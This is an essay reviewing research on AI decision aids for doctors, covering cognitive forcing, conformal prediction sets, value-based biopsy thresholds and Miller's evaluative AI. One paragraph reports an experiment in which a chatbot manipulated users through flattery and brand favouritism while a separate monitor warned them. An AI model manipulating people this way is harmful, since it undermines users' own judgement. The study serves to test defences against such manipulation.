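The study is often cited for a trade-off between how well a forcing design works and how much people like it. On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task harder. They trusted the AI less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though those two differences could be due to chance.

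When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This correlation is the better evidence for a trade-off. Buçinca and colleagues interpret it to mean that people resent the effort that makes them accurate. It could also mean that people who notice an AI's mistakes stop trusting it, in which case the errors, rather than the forcing, cause the dislike.

Forcing significantly lowered trust and liking only among the high scorers, who rated their willingness to use the system at 3.75 with plain explanations and 3.44 with forcing. Low scorers' ratings were slightly higher with forcing (3.86) than with plain explanations (3.73), though that difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, but this remains a guess because they didn't test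 a stricter design.

### An explanation without a recommendation

Miller describes forcing as withholding the recommendation while providing explanatory information. The on-demand, update and wait designs in the meal experiment all withheld the explanation too, so they don't fit this description, but a later experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina does, in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022).

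Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people think carefully about what an AI displays. They reasoned that people who do should learn from it and make better decisions later without help. In three experiments, participants made nutrition decisions with a simulated AI.

| What participants saw | Better decisions with the AI? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and explanation before they chose | Yes | No |
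| A recommendation and explanation after they made a first choice | Yes | No |
| An explanation and no recommendation | Yes | Yes |

People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation learned no more than people who saw it straight away. It seems they could accept a correction without thinking about the reasons for it, even though being wrong and then seeing a reasoned correction should be a good way to learn. People who were given only an explanation had to understand it to reach an answer.

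This is the best evidence that an aid can get people to engage with an explanation by leaving the conclusion to them. It doesn't show that the same display would reduce over-reliance. The explanation still comes from the model's analysis. If that analysis is wrong, a person who reasons carefully from it may reach the model's wrong conclusion without being shown it. Thao Le and colleagues later included an explanation-only display in an experiment on evaluative AI.

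The benefit may also depend on the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people with a high need for cognition gain more than others from cognitive forcing and from explanations without recommendations.

Learning matters more for a trainee than for most of the people in these experiments. A dermatology trainee will see thousands of lesions, some of them when the software is unavailable. A forcing design that doesn't improve her accuracy today could still be worthwhile if it makes her better at diagnosing without the aid. This is among the effects that Wang and Baiocchi want trials to measure. Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that asking her for an answer first would not be enough to produce this improvement.

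### When professionals answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the update design on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, while others had to record provisional findings first.

Radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A rule that lowers agreement equally in both cases replaces some over-reliance with under-reliance, without helping anyone catch errors. This shift matches the estimate from the meal experiment. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful. They may have felt committed to the answer they had written down.

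If so, the update design can discourage doctors from trying to disprove their first idea, as the best anaesthetists in Rudolph's study did. A doctor might be more willing to try if she entered a leading diagnosis and a runner-up, or a probability, because she could then move partway towards the AI's answer without admitting that she was wrong.

More encouragingly, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer spent no more time on their cases. Specialists have to form an opinion at some point, and recording it first changes the order of their work more than the amount.

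A randomised trial of language-model assistance found no clear difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who assessed the case first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. One group used conventional resources and scored 75%. In the other groups, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis noting where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%.

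The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The synthesis may also have mattered more than the order, because clinicians in both groups had to look at specific disagreements. A doctor who had entered basal cell carcinoma would see which of her findings the AI accepted and which it interpreted differently. In the meal experiment's update design, people had to work that out for themselves. The trial can't separate the effects of order and synthesis because it had no group that answered first but saw no synthesis.

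When the AI is this much more accurate than the clinician, she will be wrong in most of their disagreements, so anything that makes her stick to her first answer will tend to do more harm than good.

### Half-answers, questions and warnings

More recent studies have tried forms of forcing that give people something more specific to do than wait or answer first.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) left out part of the explanation so that people would have to complete it. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People with a partial explanation relied on wrong suggestions less than people with no explanation, but more than people with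 a full one.

That result supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. Anyone can add up the lengths along a path and can recognise many spelling mistakes once they see the correction. In tasks like these, a full explanation makes checking easier, and hiding half of it just adds work. Withholding information makes more sense when people can't check the explanation and would otherwise accept it anyway.

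Another approach is to ask people about the AI's plan before they read its answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 participants who used a language model for writing tasks, such as summarising a long set of product reviews. The model produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, and a second had to consider how the result would change if the model altered one of the plan's main steps. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged whether the draft was ready to use.

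Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Ghosh and colleagues also found that participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so people's preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. The exercises take roughly the same form and both make people stop and think, so the difference in results suggests that the content of the question matters as well as the interruption.

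The equivalent question for the lesion would be which assumptions the model's answer depends on. These might be that the photograph shows the whole lesion, that the dark edge is pigment and not a pen mark, or that the patient's skin resembles the skin in the training data. A doctor can check each of these by looking at the patient. She would find it much harder to say how the model's answer would change if the lesion were symmetrical.

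Forcing did less well in a preregistered experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, August 2026). The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Others learned about such tactics beforehand. The forcing was a question that half of each of these two groups also had to respond to.

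| | Share of steered recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, plus a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning led to a significant reduction. Requiring a written response added no detectable benefit. It may not have done harm either, because with about 30 people in each group, the difference between 53.7% and 63.0% could be due to chance. A conversation also differs from a single decision because interruptions can come repeatedly while the person is trying to get something else done, and she may answer them just to make them go away.

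The warning had an advantage over most forcing designs, which make people pause on every case. It appeared only when the program had detected a problem, so doctors could tell which lesions needed more thought.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, which found the clearest failure of cognitive forcing so far. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with help from an AI that gave biased recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

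One possible reason is that people had no independent way to tell that a recommendation was wrong. In the meal experiment, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, and nearly half of the people without AI identified it. But a psychiatric patient's record doesn't show whether he will become violent. Someone who thinks harder about such a case may find more reasons for the conclusion she has already seen or believes, especially if she shares the AI's bias.

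### When forcing is worth its cost

Cognitive forcing adds no information about the case. It can only get people to use what they know or can see, so it should help most when people often do well on the cases the AI gets wrong. A hospital could easily check this before building anything by asking doctors to diagnose past lesions without help and looking at how they did on the ones the model misclassified. If they did no better than chance on those, making them think longer would not help.

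It also matters how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lost about five when it was right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the net gain in points is

19 × *e* − 5 × (1 − *e*)

which is positive only when *e* is above about 21%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, forcing would cost 2.6 points. In cases like the lesion, where the model gives its own answer a 48% chance of being right, forcing would gain about seven points. The exact threshold would be different for dermatologists, and the five-point loss may not be real. Still, the same forcing design can help with a weak AI and harm with a strong one, and clinical models have been improving.

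The threshold also holds only if all errors are equally bad. If cognitive forcing helps a doctor catch melanomas that the aid has classified as harmless, but also leads her to do some unnecessary biopsies, she might want it even with a very accurate aid.

Forcing takes time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Suppose a clinic uses the 30-second wait for 100 lesions, and the AI gets 20 of them wrong. If the results from the meals carried over, forcing would correct about four of the AI's errors, add about four new ones, and take 50 minutes. Now suppose that half of the AI's errors fall among the 20 lesions it is least sure about, and the clinic applies the wait only to those 20. Forcing would then correct about two errors, add about 0.5 on average, and take ten minutes.

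Buçinca and colleagues recommend this kind of selective forcing for a small share of cases, where software predicts it will help. They suggest basing the prediction on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. The AI's uncertainty is relevant to the case and easy to explain, but using a personality score to decide how much a doctor must think about a patient would be hard to defend to the doctor or the patient.

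Selective forcing does not make doctors pause when the aid is confident but wrong, as it was in ten of its 20 errors in the example above. Doctors used to pausing only when the software requires it might also check the other answers less carefully, because they could take the lack of a pause as a sign that the answer is right. A clinic could counter this by adding a few random pauses, which would also let it measure whether the pauses improve diagnoses.

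It is harder to estimate how much goodwill an AI system loses by making users think first. One researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate demanding systems better than consumers, who usually abandon such systems even when the extra effort improves their decisions. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study give some reason to doubt this, since they had a lower opinion of the AI when they had to answer first.

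People may also become less willing to think first over time. Participants in the meal experiment answered only 12 scored questions with each design, fewer than the number of patients a dermatologist might see in a morning. After a few weeks, she may enter the first diagnosis that comes to mind to reveal the AI's answer, or read her messages during the 30-second wait. The software would still record a provisional diagnosis or a completed pause, so a clinic would have to keep comparing her final diagnoses with the biopsy results to know whether forcing still worked.

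## How do the four designs score on the six criteria, and are the scores right?

Miller scored the four designs against his six criteria and found that none fully supports more than one. His finding that every design fails on value holds up well. Several of the other scores depend on what a designer puts on the screen, and he uses "partial" in more than one sense.

| Design | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understandable |
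|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | No | Partial | Partial | No | No | No |
| Explained recommendation | No | Partial | Partial | No | Partial | Yes |
| Interpretable model | No | Partial | Partial | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | Partial | Yes |

According to Miller, "partial" means that the aid gives information about the recommended option only. His reasons are as follows:

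- *Options*: a recommendation neither adds new options nor filters out unlikely ones, and an explanation or a readable model doesn't change that. Cognitive forcing helps partially because it makes people do this themselves.
- *Possibilities and judgement*: none of the designs considers anything beyond one option.
- *Value*: none of them helps to determine what matters to the people affected.
- *Trade-offs*: contrastive explanations help, but only to compare other options with the recommended one. An interpretable model doesn't help, because people would have to calculate the trade-offs themselves. Cognitive forcing helps partially by pushing people to weigh the options.
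- *Understandable*: only the bare recommendation gives no insight into how the aid reached its answer.

### "Partial" has more than one meaning

If "partial" means information about the recommended option only, a bare recommendation should score "partial" on options as well. A doctor who hadn't thought of melanoma gains an option when the AI suggests it.

For cognitive forcing, "partial" on options means that the doctor, not the tool, comes up with the options. A paper form with three blank lines for possible diagnoses would do the same without any AI. Such a form might well be useful, but Miller treats the person's own work differently for interpretable models, which get no credit for trade-offs because the person would have to work them out.

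He could apply either rule consistently. If the person's own work counts as support, interpretable models should score at least "partial" on trade-offs. If it doesn't count, cognitive forcing should lose its "partial" on options and keep its "partial" on trade-offs only when it comes with a contrastive explanation. Its row would then match the row for explained recommendations.

That would be a fair description of the meal experiment, because the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested only added a delay to the plain-explanation screen. The "yes" for understanding also comes entirely from the explanation. If a clinic made doctors enter a diagnosis and then showed them only "melanoma", the doctors would understand the aid no better than before.

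Cognitive forcing is also a broad category. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) counts explanations shown without a recommendation as cognitive forcing, and Fok and Weld count evaluative AI, because people have to stay active when the system recommends nothing. If Fok and Weld are right, evaluative AI, which Miller proposes as an alternative, is a form of cognitive forcing, one of the designs he rejects.

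### Scores that depend on the screen

Some displays offer more support than Miller's scores indicate. The plain-explanation screen in the meal experiment gave people four replacements to choose from and the figures they needed to trade carbohydrates against flavour, although Miller gives explained recommendations a "no" on options. One display in the sepsis study compared five treatments.

Other scores look too high. An image classifier that displays "melanoma" gives no information about what might happen after a biopsy or a three-month wait, so it should score "no" on possibilities. The sepsis model should keep its "partial", because it chose treatments by estimating their effect on survival. The two scores differ because the models predict different things, and either model could be used with any of the four designs.

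The "yes" for understanding is also doubtful, because Miller's definition includes knowing when the tool fails, and explanations have seldom helped people with that. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's calculation often did less to correct its worst mistakes. Miller seems to score the information a display provides, whether or not people use it.

### Designs that can be combined

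A deeper problem with the table is that its rows aren't alternatives, because they involve different design decisions. Bare and explained recommendations differ in what people see, an interpretable model is a choice of which model to use, and cognitive forcing is a choice of when to show the result. Miller comes close to saying this when he notes that people interact with an interpretable model in the same way as with an explained recommendation.

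With two possibilities for each decision, there are eight combinations, and more if the system can show several answers. These are some that have no row of their own:

| Combination | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model with its calculation hidden | "Melanoma", from a points table that she can't see |
| Interpretable model with cognitive forcing | The points table, after she has entered her own diagnosis |
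| Bare recommendation with cognitive forcing | "Melanoma", after she has entered her own diagnosis |
| Several answers with cognitive forcing | The three likeliest diagnoses, after she has entered her own |
| Cognitive forcing with answers only on disagreement | The model's likeliest diagnoses, if they differ enough from the one she entered |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a hidden interpretable model when they gave some participants the two-feature apartment model without showing them its calculation. Miller suggests the last combination, which he calls "intervention", but lists it under evaluative AI.

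A hospital can therefore use both an interpretable model and cognitive forcing. But if it introduced both at once and diagnoses improved, it wouldn't know which change had helped.

### Several diagnoses instead of one

The gap under options is the easiest one in Miller's table to fill, because most classifiers already calculate a probability for every answer. The simplest way is to show a ranked list, such as the three most likely diagnoses. But that list always has three entries, whether the model assigns nearly all the probability to one diagnosis or spreads it almost evenly across many.

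A *prediction set* changes length with the model's uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* is a method for building such sets so that they include the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. Suppose a clinic wants its sets to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It collects 99 past lesions that the model didn't train on and whose diagnoses the laboratory has confirmed. The software then works through three steps:

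1. It gives each past lesion a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 95%, the score is 0.05. If the model gave it only 10%, the score is 0.90.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Say this is 0.88.
3. For a new lesion, it keeps every diagnosis that would score 0.88 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

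The model gives the lesion on the patient's back 48% for melanoma, 30% for basal cell carcinoma and 15% for actinic keratosis, so the doctor sees those three diagnoses. If the model had given melanoma 97%, she would see only melanoma.

In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the software takes the score in position

(*n* + 1) × (1 − α)

rounded up to a whole number. Here, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. To see why this works, imagine adding the new lesion's score to the other 99. If the new lesion comes from the same mix of patients, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set includes the true diagnosis. The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A bad model simply produces longer sets.

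The 90% is an average over all patients and may not hold for the most serious cases. Suppose that 80 of every 100 lesions are harmless and 20 are cancers. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 78 of the harmless lesions and 12 of the cancers, the overall rate is 90%, but the sets omit the true diagnosis for 8 of the 20 cancers.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines this problem with photographs of plants and other wildlife, including rare species. One of its simulated users is an expert who always picks the right species if the set includes it. This expert's accuracy on each species equals the share of that species' photographs whose sets include it, so even this expert will often misidentify a rare species if the sets tend to omit it.

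The number of past cases matters too. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the best-known guarantee holds for a sample of any size. That guarantee is an average over all the samples the clinic might have drawn, and the result from one small sample can fall well below it. With only nine past lesions, the cut-off is the highest of the nine scores. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine fall within the lowest 80% of scores, in which case the sets will include the true diagnosis less than 80% of the time. With 99 past lesions, the chance of the sets including it that rarely is below 1%.

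### What people did with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 online participants. Each participant either named objects after seeing a photograph of each for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of help so that both included the right answer about equally often.

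On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed answers. On the Reddit comments, for example, they scored 59.1%, while people given three fixed answers scored 55.4%. On the photographs, conformal sets improved accuracy significantly compared with no help, but three fixed answers did not.

The conformal sets probably helped people more by showing them when the model was sure than by offering alternatives. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, fewer than the fixed lists, and they helped most when they contained a single answer, which makes them a recommendation. In a follow-up with longer sets for the Reddit comments, accuracy was 56.9%.

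Cresswell and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with that of the model alone. On the photographs, people given conformal sets beat both the model and people without help, which is complementary performance. On the other two tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help. That answer was right 67% of the time on the Reddit comments.

This trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether a set is better than a recommendation. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) included that comparison in a large online experiment. On easy images, people with prediction sets did no better than people with a single answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets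 were small. That is encouraging for unusual cases, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because it assumes that new cases resemble past ones.

In these experiments, people could reject every answer in the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared two groups among 2,751 participants who labelled images. One group could choose only from the set, while the other could also choose an answer outside it. The group restricted to the set was more accurate.

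That result is awkward for Miller, who wants to give people more control over which options they examine. It suggests that people who chose outside the set were wrong too often for the freedom to improve accuracy overall. But a dermatologist would have better reasons than an online participant for choosing outside the set, and the strict rule guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right answer. Longer sets reduce that risk but make the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore developed a method that searches for the error rate at which people are most accurate.

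The most accurate system may still harm some patients. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system. Suppose the prediction sets omit the true diagnosis for 10 of 100 lesions, and the doctor would have diagnosed 4 of those correctly without help. Under the strict rule, the system harms those 4 patients, even if it helps her with 10 others.

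Their method keeps such cases below a limit the designer sets, using only a record of people's unaided answers. It must assume that narrowing the choice never makes a person miss a right answer that is still in the set, and no experiment can verify this for an individual case. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm in human answers from two earlier experiments.

### Why the likeliest diagnosis doesn't settle what to do

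Every design scores "no" on value, and so does Miller's own evaluative AI. This gap matters because the doctor has to choose an action as well as a diagnosis. Suppose she is deciding between a biopsy and waiting, and that missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. Let *p* be the probability of melanoma, and count a needless biopsy as one unit of harm. The expected harms are

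waiting: 50 × *p*

biopsy: 1 × (1 − *p*)

A biopsy is the better choice when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. This simple version assumes that a biopsy always detects a melanoma and ignores the other diseases the lesion might be.

For the lesion at 48%, waiting has an expected harm of 24 units and a biopsy 0.52, so the decision is easy. For a second lesion, the model gives 80% to a harmless mole, 14% to benign keratosis, 5% to melanoma and 1% to everything else. A bare recommendation would show only the most likely diagnosis, a mole. But the 5% chance of melanoma is more than twice the threshold, so the doctor should do a biopsy.

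The conformal set also fails here. With a 12% cut-off, the doctor would see mole and benign keratosis but not melanoma, the one diagnosis that should determine what she does. A shortlist of likely diagnoses can therefore score well on options and still lead to the wrong action.

Even when a set includes melanoma, the doctor needs to see its probability to compare it with the 2% threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A person can use calibrated probabilities to work out which action has the lowest expected harm, but if she sees only a set, she has to guess how to weigh its members. This counts against Miller's suggestion that an aid might highlight the likely options and withhold their probabilities. He reasonably worries that people will fixate on the most likely option, but withholding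 the probabilities makes it harder to take values into account.

### Whose values, and how would the aid know them?

The threshold depends on the ratio between the two harms. If missing a melanoma is *r* times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is

1/(1 + *r*)

A patient who puts the ratio at 50 should have the second lesion biopsied, because 5% is above her threshold of 2%, while a patient who puts it at 10 has a threshold of 9% and should wait. The lesion and probabilities are the same for both, so no improvement in the model could settle whether to biopsy.

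An aid that recommends actions has to use some ratio, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Software that displays "biopsy" whenever the probability of melanoma is above 2% applies a ratio of about 50 to every patient. The doctor can't see that from the screen, so she may treat a value judgement as a medical finding. The formula that recommended a signature bond or cash bail in Dane County worked the same way. A score of "no" on the value criterion can therefore be too generous, because applying a hidden ratio is worse than leaving the value question open.

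A profession can make the ratio explicit by agreeing on it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to clinical actions under limits on harm, cites a 2013 clinical survey that asked what risk of a major cardiac event is acceptable soon after a patient with chest pain leaves the emergency department. An answer implies a ratio. If doctors will send patients home at a risk of up to 1%, they are treating a missed event as 99 times as bad as keeping someone in hospital needlessly. A stated limit is better than a hidden one because people can criticize and revise it, but it still applies the same values to every patient.

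Another way is to ask the patient. Patient decision aids, such as leaflets and web pages, already describe the options and help people think about how much they mind each outcome. Combining one with a diagnostic model would be technically simple, but few people can say whether a missed melanoma is 10 or 50 times as bad as a scar, and their answers may change with the wording of the question.

An aid could avoid asking for a number by showing where the decision changes. A biopsy is better whenever the ratio is above

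(1 − *p*)/*p*

which is 1.1 for the lesion at 48% and 19 for the lesion at 5%. For the first, almost anyone would choose the biopsy, so the doctor doesn't need to discuss values at length. For the second, she could ask the patient whether missing a melanoma would be more or less than 19 times as bad as having a needless biopsy. Many patients would still find that difficult, but it is easier than naming a ratio, and the display would direct the conversation to the cases where the patient's answer matters.

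### Does a higher score lead to better decisions?

Miller gives no total scores and doesn't claim that the six criteria matter equally. Still, the designs with better scores mostly haven't led to better decisions in experiments. Explained recommendations score higher than unexplained ones on trade-offs and understanding, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Cognitive forcing scores higher than explanation on options, but overall accuracy in the meal experiment was about the same with both. Prediction sets offer more options than a single answer, yet people did no better with them on easy images.

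These results are a good reason not to choose an aid by counting the criteria it meets. They are weaker evidence against the criteria themselves, because nearly all the experiments measured whether people picked the right label. That measure can't show whether an aid helped people with value.

Jessica Hullman and her co-authors raise a more basic objection in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* They criticise researchers for testing explanations against every general criterion they can think of, whatever the task, and want them to specify the decision an explanation should improve and measure whether it does. Their objection is to research on explanations, but it also applies to Miller's criteria, since he uses the same six for every decision. Which of them matter depends on where people go wrong. A doctor who would never have thought of melanoma would benefit from help with options.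 If she thinks of it but underestimates its probability, she needs help with judgement. If she estimates it correctly but waits anyway, she may need help with value.

A proper test would keep the model and the cases the same and vary each kind of help separately. Suppose researchers test a list of likely diagnoses, a forecast of what would follow from each action, and a display of the ratio at which the decision changes. Turning each one on or off gives eight versions of the aid. With 160 doctors, 20 would use each version, and the researchers could estimate the effect of each kind of help by comparing the 80 doctors who had it with the 80 who didn't. Independent raters should score the eight versions on the six criteria before anyone sees the results, since knowing which aid worked could influence the scores. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with other kinds of decision.

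They would have to measure the harm that follows from each decision as well as accuracy. Imagine two doctors who each see 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, and decide which to biopsy:

| | Melanomas missed | Needless biopsies | Correct decisions | Total harm at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 2 | 50 | 94.8% | 150 |
| Doctor B | 0 | 120 | 88.0% | 120 |

Doctor B does less harm than Doctor A despite making fewer correct decisions. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that Doctor B's aid was worse. At a ratio of 10, Doctor A would do less harm, with a total of 70 compared with Doctor B's 120. The researchers would therefore need to ask patients about their values before the study began, and then judge each decision by the ratio of the patient it affected.

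## Does evidence for and against each option work better than a recommendation?

Evaluative AI, Miller's alternative to the four designs, lets the doctor choose a diagnosis to examine and then shows her the evidence for and against it. It doesn't have to recommend anything. In one experiment, people who saw evidence for every option copied fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw a recommendation, and their confidence matched their results better. But they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Two other experiments found no significant improvement in performance.

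### Bluster and Prudence

Miller explains the idea with two imaginary friends, who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer.

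When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Their preference doesn't show which friend's help leads to better decisions. Miller himself expects that people who have to use a system like Prudence will often choose to do less work.

The comparison also obscures a disadvantage of Prudence's approach. You never hear Prudence's opinion, which is worth having if Prudence is right much more often than you are.

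### Examining the lesion one diagnosis at a time

With the lesion on the patient's back, a consultation based on Miller's prototype might go like this:

1. The software greys out the four unlikely diagnoses and highlights melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, without saying which is likeliest.
2. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The software lists four findings in favour, including the scarring, and three against (the asymmetry, the itching and the recent colour change).
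3. The findings against it make her consider melanoma, so she selects that and sees a new pair of lists.
4. She asks for a direct comparison between basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, which an explanation of "melanoma" would not have given her.
5. She adds what the software doesn't know, such as the family history, makes the diagnosis, and records her reasons and the alternatives she rejected.

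Miller considers the second step the important one. The doctor starts from her own hunch, as Klein's experts do, and immediately sees the evidence that could refute it, the kind of evidence that the best anaesthetists in Rudolph's study looked for. Miller also suggests that the doctor could change a finding and ask the software to re-evaluate, or mark the findings she thinks support her diagnosis and see the strongest evidence against it.

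*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), by Le, Miller and colleagues, describes a web application of this kind for skin lesions. The user uploads a magnified photograph and selects one of the same seven diagnoses, and the software shows how strongly each visual feature counts for or against it. One version uses 12 named features, such as "irregular pigmentation". The other finds its own features and labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so the user has to infer what each one means from five example images.

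The tool's predictions were about as good as those of the neural networks it was built on. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of a disease and raises few false alarms. The best of the three networks originally scored 80.3 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for its version with unnamed features and 79.5 for its version with named features. The researchers take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate too, but a model can make correct predictions even when individual pieces of its evidence are misleading, and they did not test the tool with doctors. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues have proposed another system based on Miller's principles that lets users explore all the possible outcomes.

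### Does it deserve its scores?

Miller gives evaluative AI a "yes" on every criterion except value. The prototype justifies the "yes" on the options criterion because it narrows seven diagnoses to three. But Miller bases that score on evaluative AI forcing the decision maker to find and filter the options, and he gives the same reason for scoring cognitive forcing only "partial".

The other scores are harder to accept. Like an image classifier, the prototype covers only what the lesion is, so it should score "no" on possibilities. Miller also defines trade-offs as weighing up the other criteria, including value, which an aid can only partly support if it leaves out what the patient cares about. He scores the evaluative aid on what it could do if someone designed it well, but the four rival designs on what they typically do.

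Miller is more cautious about whether people will use such an aid properly. He asks why people who ignore recommendations and explanations would pay attention to evidence. He answers that evaluative AI gives them more control and follows a process they would naturally use, but he still calls the possibility that they will ignore the evidence "a very real risk". He also expects the design to take more effort than a recommendation and people to like it less as a result.

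### Putting a number on each finding

To list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, software has to decide which list each finding belongs in and how much it matters. One way is to calculate its *weight of evidence*, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good wrote about from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, adapted it to machine learning. For a finding and a diagnosis, the weight is

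log(how common the finding is with this diagnosis ÷ how common it is with all other diagnoses)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. If 60% of melanomas were asymmetric, compared with 20% of other lesions, the ratio would be 3, and the weight for asymmetry would be its natural logarithm, 1.10.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the software can add the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds. Here is the calculation for melanoma with three invented ratios and a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4:

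| | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Asymmetry | 3 | +1.10 |
| Recent colour change | 2.5 | +0.92 |
| Scarring | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Final odds | 0.94 | −0.06 |

Odds of 0.94 to 1 equal a probability of 48%, the same as the image model's. The doctor can see from the table that scarring counts against melanoma and that asymmetry matters most. Together, the three findings favour melanoma, with a total weight of +1.32, but the probability is still just under half because melanoma was unlikely to begin with.

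Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want software to show the starting odds separately from the evidence, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities that combine the two. In one of their examples, a model classified a breast tissue sample as malignant. The starting odds and the size of the cells counted slightly against malignancy, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly for it. If a display left out the starting odds, a doctor could easily mistake strong evidence for a high probability, especially if the disease is rare.

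### When adding up the evidence goes wrong

Simple addition assumes that the findings are independent once you know the diagnosis. Otherwise it counts shared evidence twice, as in the earlier example of the uneven border. If lesions that change colour also tend to become asymmetric, the ratio for the colour change might fall from 2.5 to 1.2 once the asymmetry is counted, and the probability of melanoma from 48% to 31%. Good's measure allows for this, because software can calculate the weight of each finding given the ones before it. But that requires far more past cases to estimate how often each combination occurs.

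Addition can also fail when there are three or more possible diagnoses, even if the findings are independent within each disease. "All other diagnoses" is then a mixture, and the first finding changes which diseases in the mixture are likely. Take an invented clinic where half of the lesions that aren't melanomas are basal cell carcinomas and half are moles:

| | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | All lesions except melanoma |
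|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Crusting | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Both | 25% | 64% | 1% | 32.5% |

Each finding alone slightly favours melanoma, because it is present in 50% of melanomas and 45% of other lesions, so adding the two weights gives a positive total. But the two findings together count against melanoma, because a lesion with both is much more likely to be a basal cell carcinoma. If the starting probability of melanoma is 20%, adding the weights raises it to 24%, while the correct figure is 16%.

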